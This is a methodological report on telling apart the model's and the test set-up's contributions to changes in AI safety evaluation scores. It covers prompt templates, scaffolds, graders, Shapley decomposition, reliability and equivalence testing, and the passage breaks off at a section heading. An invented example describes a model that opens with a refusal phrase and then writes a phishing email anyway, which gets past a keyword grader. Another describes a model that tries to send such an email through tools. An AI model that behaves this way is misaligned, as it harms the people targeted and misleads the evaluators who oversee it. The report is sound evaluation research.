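# Attributing changes in AI safety evaluation scores to the model or to the test set-up

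## What goes into a safety score besides the model

An AI safety evaluation is a test that puts a language model through a set of prepared situations and counts how often something harmful or dangerous results. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run others. The result is usually published as a percentage next to the model's name. But the people who set up the test also choose the wording of the questions, the software that runs them, a limit on the length of answers and a way of telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Each of those choices can change the percentage even when the model stays the same.

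In this report, a *model* is one fixed set of trained weights (the numbers learned in training), identified by a dated version. The *test set-up* is everything else that can affect a score.

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 500 harmful requests. The spring release responds safely to 460 of them, and the autumn release to 425. The *safe rate*, the share of responses or runs that the test's grader labels safe, has fallen from 92% to 85%. This is a fall of 7 *percentage points* (pp), the unit for the difference between two percentages. Other tests report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attacks that the grader counts as having succeeded. If every response that isn't safe counts as a success, the same results are a rise from 8% to 15%, which sounds much worse.

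The obvious headline is that the new model is less safe. But the company's evaluation team changed five other things between the two tests:

1. It rewrote the text that surrounds each request.
2. It gave the model tools and let it work in several steps, where the spring model had answered once.
3. It lowered the limit on the length of outputs.
4. It replaced a keyword rule with a second language model as the grader.
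5. It upgraded the software that runs the test.

None of this is odd behaviour for an evaluation team. Most of it is probably an improvement.

### From the question file to the percentage

The test's data file contains 500 *items*, which are individual questions or situations. One item is "Write an email that looks as if it came from the recipient's bank and asks for their password."

The model receives that sentence inside a *prompt template*, the fixed text and answer format that the test uses for every item. Evaluators who believe they are running the same test often use different templates. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many public tests, compares four software libraries that implement the same multiple-choice science test and finds that all four word the template differently. In the invented example, the spring template passed the request on almost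 unchanged, while the autumn template added instructions to reason first and then write the answer below a line marked "final reply".

Test set-ups often put a *system prompt*, a block of general instructions, before the template and the user's text. Switching models can change this prompt even if nobody edits the test. An OpenAI library that Epoch AI examined, for example, sends "You are a helpful assistant" to some models, a much longer prompt to certain Claude models and no system prompt to reasoning models.

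In spring the next step was a single call to the model, but in autumn the request went to a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control loop that wrap a model and turn its outputs into actions. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI agents on medical tasks, formally defines a scaffold as three procedures, h = (C, U, T). C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model receives. After the model responds, U carries out whatever the response called for, such as a web search, and updates the state of the task. T determines whether to stop or repeat the cycle. An agent is the pair (m, h) of a model and its scaffold, and the score measures that pair.

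In the bank email example, the spring model could at worst write harmful text, while the autumn model can look up the bank's real address, draft the message and send it with an email tool. The autumn model also has several more points where it might stop. A change to the list of tools, the wording of a tool's description or the maximum number of steps could alter the outcome even if the model's weights stayed the same.

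Sources use "harness" and "scaffold" inconsistently. Many say "harness" for the scaffold, but *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) finds the word used for three things: the scripts that run ordinary software tests, the suite that runs a model against standard tasks, and the layer that controls an agent while it works. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) from the harness (the loop that calls the model), but notes that people use both words more broadly. Epoch AI counts sampling settings and prompt templates as part of the scaffold, and other writers use "scaffold" loosely for nearly the whole test set-up. When an evaluator reports that the scaffold stayed the same, readers may need to check which parts of the set-up the word covers.

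A score also depends on *sampling settings*. A language model produces probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws a token from them. The *temperature* setting controls how random the draw is. At zero the software takes the most probable token, and higher values let in less probable ones. The default temperatures in Epoch AI's four libraries run from 0 to 1. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, notes that outputs still vary between runs at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. The guide also lists reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), whether the developer's safeguards are on or off, and the company that serves the model. Some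 providers serve a model in quantised form, with its weights stored at lower precision, which is strictly a different set of weights under the same name.

The *output limit* is the maximum number of tokens the model may produce. The autumn template asks for reasoning before the reply and the autumn limit is lower, so some outputs now end before the "final reply" line appears. *Answer extraction*, the step in which code picks out the part of the output to grade, relies on that line and returns an empty reply without it. A keyword rule that searches for a refusal finds none and labels the empty reply unsafe, which lowers the score, while a judge that looks for harmful content finds none and labels it safe, which raises the score. These steps can affect even arithmetic scores. When three government institutes gave one model the same school maths problems, the International Network of AI Safety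 Institutes (2024), as the same group was then called, traced gaps of more than 5 pp to output parsing and token limits.

The *grader* is the rule, classifier or judge model that labels a response or a run safe or unsafe. The company's old keyword rule labelled a response safe if it contained a phrase like "I can't help with that". If the model uses that phrase and then writes the bank email anyway as a "training example", the old rule labels the response safe, whereas a competent judge model would not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that graders written as code are cheap and reproducible but brittle, while judge models can handle free text but give varying verdicts and need calibration against human graders. Replacing the rule was likely a good decision, but it means that part of the 7 pp may consist of responses that were just as bad in spring.

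*Aggregation*, the step after grading, turns many labels into one percentage. Suppose the model handles the bank email and every other item safely in 90% of attempts, and the team runs each item five times. Averaging over attempts gives an expected safe rate of 90%. Counting an item as safe when most of its attempts are safe gives 99%, and requiring all five to be safe gives 59%. The invented company averaged both times and kept the same sampling settings, so neither aggregation nor sampling is among its five changes.

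All of these steps run inside a *framework*, the software that runs the test, such as Inspect or Vivaria, and its version is part of the set-up. Inspect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and combines a dataset of samples, a solver that produces answers and a scorer that grades them. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) shows how an upgrade can affect each part. On 6 October 2026, version 0.3.277 corrected two scorers that had awarded full marks whenever the target answer came out empty. Three days later, version 0.3.278 corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, with a note that baselines may shift on a rerun. At the end of the month, version 0.3.287 fixed a fault that had cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models. Because that last fix affects only Gemini, an upgrade could change how Gemini compares with other models.

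UK AISI's *Task Versioning* requires each test in the institute's public collection to carry a label such as "2-A". The number goes up whenever a change to prompts, data, scoring or parameters could mean that results for the same model are no longer comparable. The framework that runs the tests has a separate version number, so a reader comparing scores needs both.

The two scores alone are not enough to determine which of the company's five changes caused the fall. Any one of them might account for all of it, or the effects of several might cancel out. The new set-up could even be more lenient than the old one, in which case the model got worse by more than 7 percentage points.

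### What the 85% could be a claim about

How much this matters depends on who is reading. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that people read the same agent score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress and as a property of the deployed agent. They consider only the last reading well defined. For safety scores, a slightly different division is more useful.

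The most modest claim is about *the model in this set-up*. A developer who compares checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) needs little more. The developer wants to know whether the latest round of training broke something, so the set-up can be artificial as long as it doesn't change. In the example it did change, but the company could repair the comparison with a *bridging run*, a re-run of an old model in a new set-up that links the old and new scores. If the spring model also scores about 85% in the autumn set-up, there is little sign that the model got worse, at least in that set-up. Zhang and colleagues also accept comparisons in one fixed scaffold, provided that the evaluator discloses it and nobody assumes the ranking holds in other scaffolds.

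Regulators tend to want a broader claim about the model across many set-ups, because a general-purpose model ends up inside products that its developer never tested. A score from one set-up cannot support that claim. For example, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, applies to providers of models and not to AI systems. Yet its signatories recognise that risk assessment should include the system architecture and other software into which the model may be integrated, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

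Evidence for the broader claim comes from *crossed experiments*, which run every model in every set-up. *When Agents Fail* (2026), for example, runs four models in each of four scaffolds on several capability tests, repeating every task four times. This design can measure the *interaction*, which is how much the effect of a set-up differs between models. The interaction can be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that one scaffold lowered a model's safe rate by 16.8 pp on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and raised another model's by 18.8 pp on the same items. With an interaction of that size, which model is safer depends on the set-up.

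A regulator may also hear that a new scaffold made no difference. Supporting that claim requires an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the difference lies within a margin fixed beforehand (Gringras used ±2 percentage points). Failing to detect a difference is much weaker evidence, since a test with few items will miss almost any difference.

Customers need a score for *a deployed product*, meaning this model with this vendor's system prompt, tools and filters as it runs this month, rather than for the weights alone or an average over set-ups. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. A score from a bare model may describe something they will never use. A score from the product itself is closer to what they need but becomes outdated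 when the product changes. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids testing inside commercial products because their scaffolds change between releases, after which nobody can reproduce the score. That is a sensible reason for researchers to avoid such tests, but customers still need them, so they have to ask for the date of the test and for a new test after each update.

### Harmful behaviour and dangerous capability

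The bank email belongs to a test of *harmful behaviour*, which measures whether a model does something harmful when somebody asks it to or when the situation encourages it. Tests of *dangerous capability* measure whether it could, for instance whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. The International Network's guide also treats evaluations of "propensity", meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as a separate kind of test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU code likewise lists propensities as a source of risk in addition to capabilities.

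The set-up affects the two kinds of test differently. A better scaffold usually raises a capability score, and evaluators want it to. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued that the score should represent what the model can do with plausible enhancement after training, since people who steal or misuse a model can prompt it cleverly and build tools around it. A high score therefore shows that the model can do the task in at least one set-up, but a low score from a weak scaffold is only weak evidence that it can't.

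A scaffold may raise or lower a model's score on a behaviour test. One that splits a job into small steps may hide the harmful purpose from the model at each step, while one that makes the model review its plan may produce more refusals.

A model's willingness to do a task can also affect its score on a capability test, and its competence can affect its score on a behaviour test. In a capability test, a model that refuses the task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it, which is one reason why evaluators adjust prompts to reduce refusals. In a behaviour test with tools, a model can be scored as safe because it tried to do something harmful and failed. Suppose the company does its bridging run and the spring model scores 92% in the autumn set-up as well, so that the whole 7 pp difference comes from the weights. The transcripts might still show that in some runs the spring model tried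 to send the bank email but got the tool's format wrong, and that the grader labelled those runs safe because it checked only for sent messages. The autumn model would then be more dangerous in that set-up because it had become more competent, even though its willingness to refuse had not changed.

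## How a score change can be divided between model and set-up

Consider another invented company, whose published safe rate fell from 90% to 70% between two releases. It also changed the model and the test set-up at the same time, but it kept both models and both set-ups, so it can go back and run all four combinations:

| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 84% |
| New model | 88% | 70% |

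The fall from 90% in the top left to 70% in the bottom right can be divided in two ways. If the company swaps the model first, the safe rate drops to 88%, so the model accounts for 2 pp of the fall and the set-up for the other 18. If it swaps the set-up first, the rate drops to 84%, so the set-up accounts for 6 pp and the model for the other 14. Both calculations are correct, because the new model is 2 pp worse than the old one in the old set-up and 14 pp worse in the new one.

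The interaction is the difference between those two figures, −14 − (−2) = −12 pp. Comparing the effects of the set-up gives the same number, because switching to the new set-up lowers the old model's score by 6 pp and the new model's by 18 pp. So the fall of 20 pp consists of 2 pp from the model alone, 6 pp from the set-up alone and 12 pp that appear only when both change. Perhaps the interaction arises because the new model calls tools more readily and only the new set-up provides them.

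Most companies would publish just the 90% and the 70%, which are compatible with any values in the other two cells. If the old model would also score 70% in the new set-up, the new model is no worse there and the set-up explains the whole fall. If the old model would score 90%, the new set-up doesn't lower its score and the fall appears only with the new model. If it would score 60%, the new model is 10 pp safer in the new set-up, and the change of set-up has hidden an improvement. Running more items in the two published cells doesn't help, because nobody has run the other two combinations of model and set-up.

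A bridging run, which here tests the old model in the new set-up, adds the 84% score. The company then knows that its new model is 14 percentage points worse in the set-up it now uses, which may be all it needs to know. But if it stops there and reports "14 for the model, 6 for the set-up", it won't learn that the two models were nearly equal in the old set-up.

### Sharing out the interaction

People often still want a single number for the model's part. The best-known way to get one is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It averages each factor's contribution over every order of substitution. The model's share is (−2 − 14)/2 = −8 pp and the set-up's share is (−6 − 18)/2 = −12 pp, with the interaction split equally between them.

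Other rules also add up to the right total:

| Rule | Model | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the model first | −2 pp | −18 pp |
| Swap the set-up first | −14 pp | −6 pp |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | −8 pp | −12 pp |
| Share the interaction in proportion to the separate effects | −5 pp | −15 pp |

The four rows are different conventions for dividing the same 12 points between model and set-up. All four are consistent with every score in the original table, so no further experiment could show which is right.

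A good argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule under which the parts add up to the total, a factor that never affects the score gets nothing, interchangeable factors get equal parts, and the parts for two combined tests are the sums of the parts for each. Its weakness here is that it weights the two set-ups equally, so the resulting −8 describes neither. A regulator who thinks the new set-up is closer to real use has a reason to care about the 14-point change there rather than the 2-point change in the old one. A developer who wants to know how training changed the score in an unchanged test may prefer the 2. Publishing all four cells serves both.

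The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a new set-up lowers one model's rate of safe responses from 90% to 80% and another's from 60% to 40%. The first model loses 10 percentage points and the second loses 20, so the interaction is 10 points. Statisticians often analyse rates as odds, which here are the number of safe responses per unsafe one. The first model's odds fall from 9 to 4 and the second's from 1.5 to 0.67. Both fall by five ninths, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. Research on agents uses both scales.

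When two models swap rank between scaffolds, changing the scale of the scores cannot remove the reversal. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares pairings of models and scaffolds on command-line work, reports that Claude beats GPT on the Terminal-Bench test in the OpenHands scaffold but loses to it in the other three configurable scaffolds. Averaging over the four scaffolds would still give a "model effect", but which model is better would depend on the scaffold.

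### The same division with many models and set-ups

For larger grids, analysts usually write each score as a sum:

score = mean + model effect + set-up effect + interaction + run noise

The mean is the average score over the whole grid of models and set-ups. A model's effect is its average across all the set-ups minus the mean, and a set-up's effect is its average across all the models minus the mean. The interaction is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting the mean, the model's effect and the set-up's effect. The run noise is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. Separating the interaction from the noise requires more than one run per pair.

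In the invented table, the mean is 83. The old model has an effect of +4 and the new one −4, the old set-up has +6 and the new one −6, and each interaction is either +3 or −3. The new model in the new set-up scores 83 − 4 − 6 − 3 = 70. Going from old to new changes the model effect by −8 and the set-up effect by −12, which match the Shapley figures. The interaction is −3 in both the starting and final cells, so it cancels in the subtraction. An analyst who fits this equation to a two-by-two table and reads off the effects has adopted the Shapley convention, perhaps unintentionally.

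*Variance shares* summarise how much each term contributes to the spread of scores in a grid. A term's share is the sum of its squares over all the cells, divided by the total for all the terms. In the invented table, the sums are 64 for the model, 144 for the set-up and 36 for the interaction. The total is 244, so the shares are 26%, 59% and 15%. These differ from shares of the 20 pp fall, of which the Shapley value assigns 40% to the model and 60% to the set-up. Squaring exaggerates the larger effect, and a variance share describes a collection of scores, whereas the company wants to explain one change.

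*MedicalHarness* applies this method to five models in five scaffolds, with three runs of every pair on every task. It defines a "harness share" as the scaffold's part plus the interaction, divided by the total. In the invented table, the set-up's share would be (144 + 36)/244, or 74%. The model's share, calculated the same way, would be 41%, and the two would sum to 115% because both include the interaction. The definition is a valid measure of how much scores move when the scaffold changes and the model doesn't. But the study's headline figure, that the scaffold and its interaction account for "about a quarter" of the variance, combines 12% for the scaffold with 12% for the interaction, and the interaction's 12% could equally be counted as the model's.

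Zhang and colleagues define two related measures. *Harness variance* is the variance across scaffolds with the model fixed, and *model variance* is the variance across models with the scaffold fixed. *MedicalHarness* proves that when each is averaged over a complete grid, the interaction adds equally to both, so comparing them shows only whether the scaffold's main effect exceeds the model's. Zhang and colleagues claim that scaffold and interaction together outweigh the model on long tasks, and they would give up this claim if average model variance exceeded average harness variance. That test can reject the claim when it is true. If the model accounts for 40% of the variance in a grid, the scaffold for 30% and the interaction for 30%, then scaffold and interaction outweigh the model by 60% to 40%, but average model variance is 70% and average harness variance is only 60%.

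All of these figures also depend on which models are in the grid. In one of the four environments in *MedicalHarness*, leaving out two of the five models raises the ratio of harness variance to model variance from 0.64 to 1.45. Adding a very weak model to a study can easily make the choice of model look important.

### When most of the grid is empty

Public leaderboards rarely include every model in every scaffold, since most teams submit one model in the scaffold they like best. *How good is your harness?* develops a statistical method for attributing the variation in agents' scores to their models and scaffolds, and applies it to Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds comparable gains from picking the best scaffold and picking the best model, and it allows for scaffolds that suit some models better than others. These gains are easier to act on than shares of variance, but they depend on the extremes.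 A single outstanding scaffold could produce most of the scaffold gain, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

A simpler approach leaves out the interaction and fits only a model effect and a scaffold effect. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) does this for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, using scores for 20 of the 70 possible pairings of 7 models and 10 scaffolds. The fit explains 98.9% of the variance, but this doesn't show that the interaction is negligible, because an equation with 16 adjustable numbers was nearly guaranteed to fit 20 scores closely. The paper describes its results as associations, not causal effects, because some teams put in more effort or tune a scaffold to a particular model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also omits the interaction when it compares models and scaffolds across many benchmarks, so any interaction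 ends up in the error term.

One can check such a division against data from a single scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits each agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part, then compares the model parts with abilities estimated from one scaffold that had run every model. The correlation is 0.974. This is encouraging, but the average model had appeared in only about three scaffolds, including the one used for the check, and the paper suggests this may explain the high agreement.

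### Would the result hold in another set-up?

An evaluator may care less about dividing up past scores than about whether the differences between models would survive a change of set-up. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour, was built for this kind of problem. An exam board might use it to ask whether candidates would keep their order with different examiners and different questions. For models, a simple version of its coefficient is

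reliability = M / (M + I/s + N/(s × r))

where M is the variance between models, I the variance of the interaction, N the variance of the run noise, s the number of set-ups and r the number of runs in each. It estimates the squared correlation between the scores an evaluator gets and the scores that the models would average over all set-ups of that kind.

Let M be 40, I be 30 and N be 20. One run in one set-up gives 40/(40 + 30 + 20) = 0.44. Five set-ups with two runs each give 40/(40 + 6 + 2) = 0.83. Ten runs in a single set-up would use about the same resources but give only 40/(40 + 30 + 2) = 0.56. Repeating runs in one set-up reduces the noise (N) but not the interaction (I), so no number of runs there can raise the result above 40/70, or 0.57.

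Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, extend the formula to include tasks and apply it to public results for agents on capability tests. They insist that a test has no reliability until somebody specifies what it is supposed to rank. For a buyer choosing among finished agents, the fit between a model and its scaffold is part of what they are paying for, so the interaction moves to the top of the fraction. On nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of finished agents was between 0.94 and 0.99, while for rankings of the models inside them it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an infinite supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by no more than about 0.10. (They count one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, where this report would count a change of set-up.)

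The particular values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, which makes it hard to estimate how much scaffolds vary. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models. On the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web, the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The conclusion that extra tasks cannot replace extra scaffolds is more certain, because it follows from the formula whenever there is some interaction.

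The formula leaves out the average effect of a set-up, since a set-up that lowers every model's score by 6 pp doesn't change the models' order. Leaving it out is valid only if all the models went through the same set-ups. If a spring score and an autumn score come from different set-ups, the variance between set-ups belongs in the denominator as well. If that variance is 10 in the example, the 0.44 falls to 0.40. The variance also belongs in the denominator when applying a rule such as "release only above 95%", because the threshold stays fixed when the set-up changes the scores.

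### What averages out and what doesn't

How much an evaluator gains from more data depends on where the error comes from. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items, prompt wordings and repeat runs as random draws from a larger pool, so the error they contribute shrinks as the evaluator averages over more of them. The judge model, temperature and scoring method are deliberate choices, and the error they contribute stays the same size however many items the test has. That error shrinks only if the evaluator averages across several options, such as several judges. Otherwise, Messing recommends reporting how much the result changes when the choice changes.

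Error bars that leave out the variation between set-ups become less reliable as a test grows. Suppose a model has an average safe rate of 90% across many reasonable set-ups, with a standard deviation of 3 pp between set-ups. An evaluator picks one set-up and calculates a 95% interval from the items alone. With 200 items, the interval is about ±4 pp and contains the true average roughly three times in four. With 2,000 items, it narrows to ±1.3 pp and contains the average only about one time in three, because the extra items only make the estimate for that one set-up more precise. Messing finds the same pattern in a simulation with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of model responses. The share of intervals from one judge and one prompt that contained the true value fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons.

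Some published intervals are even narrower because they reflect only repeat runs of the same items. Messing advises readers to treat these as lower bounds on the uncertainty. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 are of this type, and they separate 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. After Messing adds the variation from tasks and from the interaction between model and scaffold, the intervals no longer separate any of the pairs.

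An evaluator can first run a small pilot that tests every item with every prompt wording and every judge. The evaluator then estimates each variance component from the pilot and divides it by the number of items, wordings or judges in a proposed design to predict the error before running the full test. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, going from one wording and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

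An evaluator still has to decide which set-ups belong in the pool. Messing tried five prompt wordings on a test of general knowledge and excluded one because it lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off at the length limit. Prompts account for under 3% of the variance in the average score with the other four wordings, but 70% if the fifth is included and its cut-off responses are marked wrong. Excluding a broken prompt seems right, but people will disagree about less obvious cases, and a claim that prompts hardly matter depends on which prompts were included.

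### Could it be chance?

The example of the four cells treated every percentage as exact. In practice each one comes from a limited number of items, and a different sample would have given a different number. For a fall from 90% to 85% on 200 items each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.033, or 3.3 pp

The fall of 5 pp is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual cut-off of about 2. A 95% interval runs from a fall of 11.5 pp to a rise of 1.5 pp. A team would need about 680 items on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size. In the example with the bank email, the fall from 92% to 85% on 500 items is about 3.5 standard errors. That fall is unlikely to be due to the sample of items, but either the model or the set-up could have caused it.

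Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than main effects. If each of the four cells in the invented table came from its own 200 items, the model's Shapley part of −8 pp would have a standard error of 2.6 pp, and the interaction of −12 pp would have a standard error of 5.2 pp. Halving the interaction's standard error to match the model's would take four times as many items. The same problem arose in *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested four models in five scaffolds on compliance with banking rules. With 156 cases in every cell, its test for an interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, which the paper describes as suggestive and not conclusive. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that the set-up affects all models alike.

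Running both models on the same items usually reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because some items are hard for every model. In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator looks only at items where the outcome changed. Suppose that on 200 shared items, 14 go from safe to unsafe and 4 go the other way. The net fall is again 10 items, or 5 pp, but the standard error is now 2.1 pp instead of 3.3 pp, so the fall is 2.4 standard errors.

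Pairing results by task does not make up for having very few tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% across four scaffolds. It passed 6 tasks with the best scaffold that it failed with the worst, and failed 2 that it passed with the worst. Eight fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

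A paired comparison can also show changes that don't appear in the totals. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 82.1% in two different scaffolds, but the outcomes differ on 12 of 39 tasks. The paper takes this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. That may well be true, but two runs in the same scaffold also differ on some tasks, so the 12 should be compared with the number of differences between repeat runs. It is also close to the 11.5 differences expected if success in one scaffold were unrelated to success in the other.

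Items that resemble each other need a *clustered* analysis. If a test consists of 40 scenarios in five wordings each, its 200 items are not independent. When the correlation between wordings of one scenario is 0.5, the 200 items provide about as much information as 67 independent ones, and the standard error in the first example grows from 3.3 to 5.7 pp. Repeat runs of one item are an extreme case of such resemblance. *MedicalHarness* averages the three runs of each task, then resamples whole tasks to get its intervals. In its experiments on individual mechanisms, it also drops a pair if either run had a technical failure. It then repeats the analysis with every dropped run counted as a failed task, because some of those failures stemmed from the model's own output or actions.

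### Showing that nothing changed

Sometimes the evaluator hopes to find no difference, for example after a software upgrade. An equivalence test succeeds only if a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin that the evaluator fixed beforehand. (The 90% comes from running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each edge of the margin.)

Showing that two scores are equivalent takes a lot of data. With 200 items on each side and safe rates near 90%, the confidence interval for the difference is about ±5 percentage points, so a test with a margin of ±2 points could not show equivalence even if the scores were identical. An 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference requires about 3,900 unpaired items on each side. Most teams that report "no significant difference" have far fewer.

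A one-sided version tests only whether something is not meaningfully worse. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) preregistered comparisons of this kind between a plain baseline and scaffolds found by automated search. Of 12 comparisons, 7 held, 4 failed and 1 was inconclusive. A separate verdict for inconclusive results is useful in safety tests, where a team under pressure to release could otherwise easily count them as passes.

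Percentage points can be a poor unit for the margin when harm is rare. At a safe rate of 99%, a margin of 2 pp would allow unsafe responses to triple, from 1% to 3%. Pooling models is also risky, because opposite effects can cancel out. On the sycophancy test, Gringras found effects of −16.8 pp for one model and +18.8 pp for another, which average to +1 pp, within a margin of ±2 pp.

### Starting with the cheapest check

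Most evaluators can't test every combination of model and set-up for every release, but they can start with checks that need few resources and stop when they have explained the score change.

Regrading saved outputs takes the fewest resources. The company with the bank email can grade its 500 spring responses with the autumn judge, and its autumn responses with the old keyword rule, without running either assistant again. This isolates the effects of extraction, grading and aggregation, which happen after the model has finished. *MedicalHarness* gives an idea of how much these steps can matter. It accepts answers that a model states in its final reply but never writes to the answer file. Without that allowance, one model's scores on a memory task would fall from between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the scaffold, to between 0.20 and 0.43. Regrading cannot recover text that a lower output limit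 cut off, and it is impossible if the company kept only the labels.

Reading the saved transcripts takes little extra work and may point to a cause. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that, with one model, the scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than two others on a set of tasks that could detect differences of 5 points. In 34 of OpenCode's runs, the last response had hit the output limit, and all but one of those runs failed. Responses in 52 of Claude Code's runs also hit that scaffold's own limit, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue.

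The next check is the bridging run, which tests the old model in the new set-up and takes one more pass through the test. The old model must still be available, so a company that relies on another firm's models should do this before the provider retires the old version. One old model may not be enough. *Benchmarks as Software* repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared 19 agents on the old and new versions. The agents' order barely changed, but their scores rose by different amounts, up to 12 percentage points. An evaluator who had bridged with a single agent could not have reliably converted the others' scores. Running the new model in the old set-up takes about one more pass and completes the two-by-two table of models and set-ups.

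If the set-up matters, the evaluator can swap one component at a time. The company with five changes would start from its autumn set-up and undo each change on its own, which takes five runs per model. *MedicalHarness* built a small scaffold for this purpose, with switches that turn off summarising, planning or direct access to tools while the rest of the loop stays the same. The separate effects will usually not add up to the total, because components interact with each other as well as with the model. Undoing changes from the autumn set-up can also give different answers from adding them to the spring one, for the same reason that the two routes through the invented table did.

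Some components are used too rarely for a swap to produce a detectable difference. In the off-the-shelf scaffolds that *MedicalHarness* compares, summarising occurred in only 2% to 5% of runs. With the 69 to 96 paired runs available per environment, switching it off would produce an expected difference of at most 1.2 to 2.3 standard errors, even if every summary had turned a failure into a success. It makes sense to count how often a component is used before testing its removal. For its own experiment, *MedicalHarness* reduced the amount of text a model could receive so that summarising would happen more often, and it measured the effects under that tighter limit.

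Crossing all the factors, which means testing every combination, takes the most runs. Five changes that are each on or off, combined with two models, make 64 cells. With 500 items per cell, that is 32,000 runs before any repeats. *MedicalHarness* limited the size of its main grid by treating each scaffold as one bundle, and still needed 8,025 runs for 107 tasks. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot first, to find the one or two factors that account for most of the variance. If the pilot pointed to the judge and the tools, the company could cross just those with its two models, for eight cells and 4,000 runs. The pilot would have to vary components together, because one that matters only in combination with another can appear to have no effect when components are swapped one at a time.

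## Experiments that change only the prompt or the scenario

An evaluator can measure the effect of a prompt by rewriting only the text around the test items and keeping the model, the items and the grader fixed. Researchers first did this on capability tests, where trivial edits changed scores substantially. The graders turned out to cause some of those changes, and the same problem has since appeared in safety tests.

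### Formatting and paraphrase

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of test questions. They varied details that carry no meaning, such as the capital letters, colons and double bar in "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)". They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats, and drew ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They recorded the *spread*, a model's accuracy in the best format minus its accuracy in the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with bigger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions).

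A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using one format for every model would not have made comparisons fair. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions. For 25 of the tasks, a language model wrote the paraphrases and human annotators removed the faulty ones, which left more than 4,000. Changing the word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of one model, Flan-T5-large, by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Performance differed between paraphrases by more than chance on 21 of the 25 tasks. On 15 of the 25, two of the paraphrases put the models in mostly opposite orders, but this is weaker evidence.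 A task with 200 paraphrases has 19,900 pairs, and each paraphrase ran on only 100 samples, so the most conflicting pair would disagree strongly even if wording had a modest effect.

*Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) gave an early hint about the cause. The study used 8 to 18 prompt templates for each of five English language tasks and their Japanese counterparts. After models were fine-tuned on a single template, their scores on some tasks depended heavily on whether a new template asked for a letter or a number. Using software to force the output into the required format raised the chat version of Llama-2-13B from 39% to 50% on English commonsense questions, with no extra training. On a reading test, the same model matched the reference answer exactly for 14% of questions but scored 73% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words,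 so much of what it lost under exact matching was due to the form of its answers.

### How much of the effect came from scoring

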